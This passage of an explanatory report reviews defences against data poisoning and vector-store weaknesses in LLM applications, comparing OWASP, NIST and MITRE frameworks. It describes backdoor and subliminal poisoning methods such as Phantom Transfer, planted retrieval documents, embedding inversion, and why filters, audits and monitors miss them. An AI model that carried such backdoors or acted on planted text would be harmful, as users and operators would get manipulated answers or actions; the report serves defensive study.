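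For document stores, OWASP recommends accepting data "only from trusted and verified sources". A hiring system can't follow that advice because its purpose is to read documents from strangers. OWASP also suggests extracting text with tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content. This suits a hiring system better, but such tools would not catch lies written in visible text.

### In training

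Most filters rely on poisoned examples looking different from good ones. NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes an early method that discards an example if adding it to the training set makes the model less accurate. This should work against a contractor who scrambles thousands of answers, but it is poor at detecting backdoors, because a backdoored model stays accurate on ordinary questions. Other methods look for outliers or clusters of similar examples. NIST notes that these methods work better when the poison makes up a large share of the data, and that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

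OWASP also recommends monitoring training loss, a measure of the model's errors as it learns. Wan's team had proposed filtering out high-loss examples, on the assumption that a model learns ordinary tasks faster than poisoned ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tests this filter on an attack that teaches a model to refuse requests about chosen subjects, using 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as random deletion would, which left their share of the data at about 1%. The researchers suspect that the model learned the poisoned examples easily because its safety training had already taught it to refuse.

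Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave filters a harder test in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a "teacher" model to admire a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to write short answers to 52,000 general requests. They then used about 100 search patterns to remove every answer that mentioned the subject, and also removed every answer in which a second model detected any admiration. The remaining answers looked like training data for concise writing; one converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Yet other models fine-tuned on these answers named the chosen subject far more often when asked for their favourites.

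None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped the attack. In one, a judging model received a full description of the attack and looked for affected answers. In another, a model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on known poisoned examples picked the right source out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The judging model and a check on word frequencies did stop standard attacks. Filters therefore seem worth having against ordinary poison, but a clean result doesn't rule out poisoning.

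The main Phantom Transfer datasets were entirely poisoned. When the researchers diluted one with clean data, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned. Adding clean data should therefore help against Phantom Transfer, although it did little against the backdoor that Souly's team planted. An outsider who can add only a few hundred examples may not be able to mount the attack, but a supplier who provides a whole fine-tuning set could. Checking that supplier is likely to help more than checking the text.

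Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the finished model. Their audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a password. Tests designed for triggers have done better on simple cases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches them for working triggers. It identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so a company that only rents access to a model can't scan it. Backdoors whose output varies, such as those that insert different flaws into code, are also harder to find.

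If a poisoned model reaches customers, NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces the misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. This is a good reason to keep old training sets and their provenance records.

### In the store

OWASP recommends both partitions and permission-aware stores. Partitions keep each group's documents apart, so a search in one can't return text from another. Permissions let groups share an index, provided the software checks what each user may read. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* has separate controls for the confidentiality and the integrity of retrieved data. Permission to read is likewise separate from permission to write, so the boiler company could let every employee read the manuals but only the purchasing manager replace them.

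The timing of the permission check also matters. If the software picks the best two matches for the purchasing buyer's question and only then removes the personnel file, the buyer gets one document instead of two. This loss is greater when users can read only a small part of the store. Suppose an employee may read 5% of the documents and the software retrieves ten without regard to permissions. If permissions are unrelated to the topic, the chance that all ten are forbidden is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Developers who see this many empty answers may be tempted to loosen the check.

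Permissions also need a rule for embeddings. *AI Data Protection in 2026*, an account of OWASP's data security guide by the consultancy Elevate, reports that an embedding should inherit the classification of its source document. This rule takes little effort to apply and matches the advice of Morris and colleagues.

FINOS lists encryption alongside access management and auditing. Ordinary encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but the database has to decrypt the embeddings to search them, so encryption would not have protected Milvus customers from an intruder with administrator rights. A managed service takes over some of this work. TechTarget says these services offer mature encryption and monitoring but make customers dependent on the provider and raise questions about third-party access, while companies that host their own stores have to patch them.

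Some products encrypt embeddings but keep them searchable. A simple version rotates every arrow by the same secret angle. In the shop example, a quarter turn changes the question from (4, 3) to (−3, 4) and the refund sentence from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Their similarity is still (12 + 12)/25, or 0.96, so the search returns the same results. A thief who doesn't know the angle can't feed the numbers straight into vec2text. Real schemes are more elaborate, but any scheme that preserves similarities also preserves some of the geometry that vec2vec relies on. A large encrypted store may therefore still be vulnerable to that kind of attack.

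Adding random noise takes fewer resources. Morris and colleagues found a level that lowered the quality of search results by only about 2% and cut the reconstructions' word-overlap score to 13% of its original value. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* reports that quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, also reduces the risk and is simpler to apply. These results against vec2text are encouraging, but Kim, Kang and colleagues found in 2026 that standard defences, including noise designed to guarantee privacy, did not effectively stop a newer attack, Zero2Text. Noise also protects less if a thief can collect several noisy embeddings of the same text, because averaging 100 of them reduces the random noise to a tenth. The company should therefore generate the noise once for each text and reuse it whenever it rebuilds the store.

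For most companies, blocking unauthorized access to the vector store and keeping confidential documents out of shared indexes will matter more than any protection applied to the embeddings themselves.

### At retrieval

Permission checks don't stop a planted document that everyone is allowed to read. Defences against such documents try to keep the search from retrieving them, or to keep a few of them from determining the answer.

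Zou and colleagues tried several simple defences against PoisonedRAG. Rewording the user's question before the search made a planted text less likely to match it, but the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five, so that genuine texts could outnumber the planted ones, still left a success rate of 41% on HotpotQA and gave the model ten times as much text to process for every question. Combining vector search with another search method did better in *Semantic Chameleon*, but the attack tested there needed two kinds of planted document to appear together.

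RobustRAG, introduced by Chong Xiang and colleagues in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. If most of the texts are genuine, a planted one can't influence how the model reads the others. If the software requires at least two texts to support an answer, a single planted text fails, but so does the shop's only genuine page on refunds. If 30% of customers' questions have only one page that answers them, the shop could lose the right answers to that 30%. If the software requires only one supporting text, the planted answer can still be chosen. Voting therefore suits a store of news articles better than a company wiki, where each fact tends to have only one page.

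RobustRAG also needs most of the retrieved texts to be genuine. Minseok Kim, Hankook Lee and Hyungjoon Koo tested it in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) with four planted texts for every genuine one. Their own defence, RAGDefender, looks for suspicious groups among the retrieved texts and removes them before passing the rest to the model.

| Defence | Attack success against Google's Gemini |
|---|---|
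| None | 89% |
| RobustRAG | 69% |
| Discern-and-Answer, which has the model look for conflicting texts | 24% |
| RAGDefender | As low as 2% |

The RAGDefender figure is a best case reported by its designers. The method relies on planted texts resembling one another, so it may do less well against CorruptRAG or Phantom, which are designed to work with fewer. It could also discard genuine pages that repeat the same policy. Baolei Zhang and colleagues evaluated seven defences and 13 attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and concluded that current defences don't give robust protection. They also found that attacks were much less effective on expanded versions of the usual test datasets, so the attacks' success on the standard tests may partly be due to those tests having too few good texts.

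OWASP recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. If a technician reports a wrong gas setting, the log can show which page the assistant retrieved and who else received it. It might also reveal an unusual run of searches by someone probing the store for secrets. But a log that records the retrieved text becomes a second copy of confidential documents, and OWASP's data security guide has an entry on excessive telemetry (DSGAI14). Recording only document numbers, versions and user names would preserve most of the log's value while copying far less confidential material.

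### A remedy that creates another exposure

OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry recommends storing user-supplied information in a vector database and using retrieval to reduce false answers. It doesn't direct readers to the warnings in the vector entry, so a team could follow the advice without learning of the risks.

The two entries don't strictly contradict each other, because customers' messages can pose one danger in a training set and a different one in a document store. The main advantage of the store is that staff can correct it without retraining the model. The store can also restrict a message to one customer. A model's parameters have no such permissions, so if the model has memorised the message, any user may be able to extract it.

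Against this, a store makes attacks easier and quicker to take effect. A simple formula shows when the exchange is worthwhile:

yearly cost = incidents per year × (harm per day × days until repaired + cost of repair)

As an invented example, suppose bad data cause $1,000 of harm a day, whether they are in the training data or the document store. Poisoned training data cause one incident every ten years, which lasts 120 days and costs $100,000 to repair, for an average total cost of $22,000 a year. The document store has an incident every year, but staff can repair it for $500 within a day of noticing it. The store is cheaper if they notice within about 20 days. If nobody notices for three months, it costs more than four times as much as the training data. With other figures, too, a store's errors would cost little only if someone found them soon.

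OWASP's advice therefore seems to be a trade-off. It is usually a good one for user-supplied data, as long as the company adds the permissions, validation and logs from the vector entry. The second recommendation deserves more caution, because retrieval may correct an outdated model but doesn't remove a backdoor, and the model may ignore the retrieved text.

The poisoning entry in the 2026 edition now covers retrieval, so a team reading only that entry would learn that outsiders can poison the store itself. A summary by the software company Superblocks (2026) lists provenance tracking and anomaly detection as the main measures against poisoning, and puts grounding answers in retrieved text under Misinformation (LLM07:2026). A company that follows the grounding advice still has to build the kind of store that LLM09:2026 warns about.

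### Preventing deception or containing it

Every control described so far tries to keep bad data from misleading the model. Containment assumes that some will. Invicti quotes OWASP's 2026 guidance on this point: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." NIST suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage from output that an attacker controls.

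One argument for this view is that attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of planted texts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Attackers can also study a filter and adapt to it, as Draganov's team did. A limit outside the model doesn't depend on how convincing the text is.

Suppose the shop's assistant can issue refunds and has the backdoor from the earlier example, so that an odd phrase makes it approve any request. If ordinary software caps refunds at $50 each and 20 a day, the attacker can take at most $1,000 a day, even if the shop never finds the phrase. For Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026), Respan describes similar measures, such as giving each operation only the permissions it needs and using fixed rules to recheck important actions just before they happen. OWASP (2026) has also taken over the Agent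 Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent is running.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a design called CaMeL that goes further.

1. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted text.
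2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an address. It can't take any action.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. It could, for instance, refuse to send a confidential file to an address found in an email from a stranger.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, the system completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The seven-point loss is moderate given the guarantees, but someone also has to write and maintain the rules.

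Containment helps much less when the harm comes from the answer itself. CaMeL is not designed to stop attacks that only change the text a user reads, such as a misleading summary of an email. If the shop's assistant gives out a scammer's phone number, limits on the assistant's permissions can't stop the customer from calling it. They also can't stop a technician from using a false gas setting. A confidential answer can't be taken back once someone has read it. Restricting permissions also doesn't help much when the system needs them for its work. For example, a coding assistant has to be able to write code, so it could write a flaw.

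These failures don't require an attacker. Mend.io points to incidents in the data behind the 2026 list in which the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Asking a person to approve each answer is a weak safeguard if that person can't check it independently, which is often why they asked the assistant.

Comparing answers with a trusted source can do better. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of defences, cites a method by Daniel Alber and colleagues that checks medical output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other concepts. In their 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, the method caught 91.9% of harmful content, but the study's combined accuracy score implies that about one warning in five was false. A doctor who can look up the answer could tolerate that, but it would be more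 of a problem for a patient who can't. Most companies also lack a comparable database of their own products and policies.

A narrower check may be enough for the most dangerous answers. The boiler company could keep the permitted gas pressure for each model in a small table that two engineers approve, and have ordinary software block any answer outside the range. An attacker who altered the manual would have to alter the table too. The table would still need preventive controls (a vetted source, restricted editing and a record of changes), but the company would have to protect a few hundred numbers instead of every document in the store.

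## Rankings and crosswalks between the frameworks

Few companies can afford every control that the frameworks recommend. A company can use OWASP's ranked list to decide what to fix first, and crosswalks, which match the entries of one framework to those of another, to avoid repeating the work for each customer or regulator. Both are only rough guides to data poisoning and vector store weaknesses.

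### Votes and incidents in OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP ranked its earlier lists on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition it also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail. The practitioners' vote makes up about 75% of the ranking and the incidents about 25%. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and they didn't want one noisy year of data to override that consensus.

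The practitioner and incident rankings were close for Sensitive Information Disclosure (second) and Excessive Agency (third). They differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top by incidents.

Data poisoning fell from fourth to fifth and vector store weaknesses from eighth to ninth. Invicti, ReversingLabs and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describe the ranking method but don't give separate vote and incident positions for either entry, so it isn't clear which input lowered them.

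Between the 2025 and 2026 lists, only Excessive Agency passed data poisoning, rising from sixth to third. Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption (attacks that run up an application's computing bill) both passed vector weaknesses, while Improper Output Handling dropped below them. Misinformation rose because of the incident data. Mend.io attributes Unbounded Consumption's rise to the vote, while Superblocks attributes it to the incident data. Vector weaknesses therefore lost at least one place because of evidence about a different risk, so that drop doesn't show that vector stores have become safer.

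### How far a quarter-weight can move an entry

Suppose, for illustration, that OWASP gave each entry a score from 0 to 100 for the vote and another for the incidents. Then

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

All the scores in this table are invented.

| Entry | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Model Poisoning | 70 | 20 | 57.5 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 50 | 20 | 42.5 |
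| Misinformation | 35 | 90 | 48.75 |

On the vote alone, misinformation would rank last of the three. Counting incidents moves it above vector weaknesses but not above poisoning. To overtake another entry, one that trails in the vote needs a lead on incidents more than three times its vote deficit. Since the scores stop at 100, incidents can't make up a deficit of more than about 33 points.

How far incidents can move an entry depends on how close the vote was. If the entries' vote scores were 10 points apart, incidents could move an entry past three others at most. If the scores were two points apart, incidents could move the last entry to first place. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP's leaders consider the quarter-weight enough to shift an entry "by a tier" when the inputs differ widely.

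OWASP probably didn't just take a weighted average of each entry's two ranks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranked about second on both, would average about 2 and take first place. Prompt injection still finished first, so it must have had a large lead in the vote, unless the leaders adjusted the result afterwards.

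### What incident counts leave out

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the low prompt injection count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because a low count could also mean that few people attempted injection or that few victims noticed.

For poisoning, the last of these is a serious possibility. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, and a customer who receives a false answer may never find out. The number of incidents in a public database is roughly

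attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that someone publishes

The following invented figures show how two very different risks can leave the same record.

| | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10,000 | 1%, or 100 | 50%, or 50 | 20%, or 10 |
| Poisoning | 2,000 | 50%, or 1,000 | 5%, or 50 | 20%, or 10 |

Each risk accounts for ten records in the database, but poisoning has succeeded ten times as often. The injection count is low because strong defences have prevented harm, whereas poisoning has caused harm that is missing from the records. Better detection would raise the poisoning count even if attackers did nothing new.

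Some kinds of event are also more likely than others to reach the last step, publication. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many organisations use, such as the broken login in Milvus. If someone plants a false page in one company's wiki, there is no product to patch, and the company has little reason to announce it. The same is true when an employee comes across a colleague's personnel file. A database of AI harms could include both cases, but only if somebody made them public.

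Sorting the incidents may introduce further errors. OWASP left out 1,075 incidents for lack of detail, and poisoning could easily be over-represented among them, because victims often can't establish why a model misbehaved. A planted document could also count as prompt injection, poisoning or a vector weakness. If the classifiers usually chose prompt injection, the other two entries would look rarer than they are.

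The vote has its own biases. Mend.io argues that practitioners watch for attackers and underrate failures that don't involve one. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, notes that Steve Wilson, who led the project with Rock Lambros, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. His job is a reason to welcome evidence from outside the industry, though it doesn't make the ranking wrong.

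A deliberate search would probably reveal more about poisoning than additional incident reports would. For example, researchers could run a backdoor scanner over a random sample of public models. They would miss any backdoors the scanner can't detect, but the result wouldn't depend on victims noticing and reporting attacks.

### Alternatives to a ranking

NIST and MITRE avoid these problems by not ranking attacks. MITRE's maturity ratings are the closest to a ranking, but a technique counts as "realized" after one documented real attack, however rarely it is used. The ratings are therefore less sensitive to under-reporting than a count, but they do little to help a company choose among realized techniques when it can't afford to address them all.

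Such a company does better to rank these risks by its own estimates. OWASP ranks poisoning four places above vector weaknesses, but the boiler company's risk register reverses that order. In the register, exposed personnel files, a vector weakness, had an expected cost of $32,000 a year, compared with $2,000 for planted support tickets, a form of poisoning. (The files could also count as Sensitive Information Disclosure, which OWASP ranks second.) OWASP ranks risks for LLM applications in general, most of which presumably don't let 400 employees search personnel files, as the boiler company's did.

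OWASP's 2026 document also includes a diagram that groups the risks by their part in an attack. The Taiwanese blogger Eric (2026) describes its three rings in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* ("complete overview"). The outer ring contains the ways in, the middle ring the risks that amplify an attack, and the centre the final harm. Vector weaknesses, ninth on the list, are in the middle ring, along with Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure and Improper Output Handling. Vector weaknesses can therefore determine how much damage the first risk on the list does. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, for example, an email was the way in, and retrieval put confidential material within the attacker's reach.

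A severity score is narrower than a ranking because it applies to one flaw in one system. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS, the usual 0–10 severity scale for software flaws, to agents. Version 0.5, a 2025 draft, averages a flaw's CVSS score with a second score for ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy and lasting memory, then adjusts the result for evidence that attackers have used the flaw. Suppose a flaw that lets outsiders write to an assistant's memory has a CVSS score of 6. Before the adjustment, it would score (6 + 8)/2 = 7 in a highly autonomous agent with a trait score of 8, but 4 in a simple assistant with a trait score of 2. The second result is a little odd because it is lower than the flaw's CVSS score.

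Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* uses AIVSS to score the risks on OWASP's agentic list twice, once for supervised agents and once for autonomous ones. Autonomy adds 1.79 points on average. Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) is on that list, but the crosswalk has no AIVSS scores for the poisoning and vector entries on OWASP's LLM list. The scores measure only severity, so a company assessing its risk would also have to estimate how often an attack is likely to happen.

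### The published crosswalks

OWASP's 2025 list gave links to other frameworks within its entries. In the 2026 edition, one appendix maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, which Invicti lists:

- MITRE's ATLAS, its ATT&CK catalogue of conventional intrusion techniques, and its CWE catalogue of software weaknesses;
- NIST's AI RMF and Generative AI Profile;
- OWASP's agentic list, data security guide and AIVSS;
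- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix.

The appendix also gives the version of each framework, which matters most for ATLAS because of its monthly updates.

OWASP's data security initiative publishes a larger crosswalk. OWASP describes a version that maps 41 entries (the ten LLM risks of 2025, the ten agentic risks and the 21 data security risks) to 21 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, the PCI DSS standard for card payments and the ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems. The newest release, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), dates from 1 September and maps 51 entries from four lists to 25 frameworks. Readers should check which edition of the LLM list a version follows before using it.

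### Poisoning and vector weaknesses across a crosswalk

The table shows how the two entries match other frameworks, judging by the definitions compared in earlier sections. OWASP's own matches may differ.

| Framework | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP data security guide | DSGAI04, DSGAI05, DSGAI21 | DSGAI11, DSGAI13, DSGAI18; DSGAI04 for planted text |
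| OWASP agentic list | ASI06 for memory and retrieved data; ASI04 for suppliers | ASI06 for planted text; nothing by name for embedding inversion |
| MITRE ATLAS | *Poison Training Data*, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, *Manipulate AI Model*, *Publish Poisoned Models*, *RAG Poisoning* | *RAG Poisoning*, *RAG Databases*; nothing by name for embedding inversion |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Data poisoning, under Information Security | Indirect prompt injection for planted instructions; nothing for embedding inversion |
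| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | MAP 2.3, MAP 4.1 | MAP 4.1, MAP 4.2; nothing specific to embedding inversion |

An item in either framework can match several in the other. The OWASP poisoning entry corresponds to six ATLAS techniques, and one of these, *RAG Poisoning*, corresponds to three OWASP entries (prompt injection, poisoning and vector weaknesses). An analyst who converted ten cases of *RAG Poisoning* by counting every match would report 30 OWASP incidents. Choosing one match per case avoids this inflation but hides the overlap.

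Users also cannot safely chain matches from one framework to a second and then to a third, because they could easily link unrelated attacks. For example, OWASP's vector entry includes embedding inversion and matches *RAG Poisoning*, but recovering text from a stolen embedding has nothing to do with planting a document.

Gaps are harder to spot than bad matches. The vector entry has at least one match in every framework in the table, so a report with one line per entry would mark it as covered by all of them. But ATLAS clearly matches only two of the entry's five risks, unauthorised access and data poisoning, and embedding inversion has a good match in only one of the five frameworks. A company concerned about inversion would need a crosswalk with a separate line for each risk.

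The shorter report can be tempting because it is quick to produce. In Guilherme Junior's web application, a user ticks the frameworks that a company follows and sees its gaps in about a minute. The application labels this result "Self-Assessed". To earn the top label, "Tool-Validated", the company needs evidence such as test results for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so it could earn that label without having tested for either data poisoning or vector store weaknesses.

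### Why a match is not compliance

A crosswalk usually records that two items are related, but not how. NIST's guidance on mapping standards, IR 8477 (2024), treats this as the simplest kind of mapping. More informative mappings record whether one item supports, contains or only partly overlaps with the other.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act and control A.7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 both call for records of where data came from, so a crosswalk could reasonably match them. But only A.7.5 extends to retrieved documents, so an organization with excellent records for its training data but none for its vector store could satisfy that part of Article 10 and still fall short of A.7.5. Records that pass an ISO audit might also be too vague to satisfy a regulator.

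Many matches also connect a threat to a task that can be completed without removing the threat. Under MAP 4.2, the boiler company has to list the controls on its vector store. If it writes "no permissions on personnel files" and does nothing more, it has completed the task, but every employee can still read the files.

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Keerthana Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure the gaps in NIST's AI RMF 1.0, a UK toolkit for AI and data protection, and the EU's ALTAI self-assessment list. They identified 136 concerns. By their count, NIST's framework failed to address 69% of the risks they identified in it, and the UK toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. These percentages depend heavily on which concerns the researchers included and what they counted as addressing one. NIST also deliberately leaves detail to its profiles, so a low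 score for the framework alone is unsurprising. The study supports using the AI RMF together with a threat list, but it doesn't measure the security of companies that follow the framework.

Percentages taken from a crosswalk need similar care. Guilherme Junior puts 52% of the data security guide's "threat surface" in one layer of MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's seven-layer model of AI threats. The figure presumably counts entries, since 11 of the guide's 21 entries would make 52%. If so, it doesn't measure how many attacks occur at that layer.

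### One number, three risks

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the numbers change with each edition. Fixing LLM08 meant limiting an agent's permissions under the 2023 list and securing the vector store under the 2025 list. Under the current list, it means protecting hidden instructions.

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
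| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

Numbers from different versions of the list are especially easy to confuse when using a crosswalk. LLM09 is the current number for vector weaknesses, but in a crosswalk that follows the 2025 list it refers to misinformation. A reader who looks it up there will find the wrong controls and may not notice, because some of them also concern retrieval.

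Press coverage has added to the confusion. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* includes a table with seven of the ten 2026 numbers wrong. The table lists poisoning as LLM04 and "Vector and Memory Flaws" as LLM07. It also lists Improper Output Handling sixth, although the article's text correctly puts it tenth. The Japanese site TechFeed repeats this error, listing output handling as LLM06 in the same sentence that reports its fall to tenth place.

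Other guides mix editions. *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (Simpson, 2026), published in October, advertises advice on "model theft", which hasn't been an entry since the 2023 edition. ReversingLabs swaps the sixth and seventh entries, putting Misinformation ahead of Unbounded Consumption. It also says that the embedding entry now covers terminal commands and automatically fetched links, which Invicti correctly assigns to Improper Output Handling. Invicti and Superblocks both call Excessive Agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison by a security testing company, instead names Unbounded Consumption, which rose four places.

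OWASP's own site was also unreliable at first. Eric found that on 12 August 2026 its main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new document was already elsewhere on the site. The safest source is the 2026 document itself. Among secondary sources, Invicti, Citadelo, Superblocks and SC Media all give the order correctly. A quick way to check any other list is to see whether it puts poisoning fifth, Unbounded Consumption sixth, vector weaknesses ninth and Improper Output Handling last.
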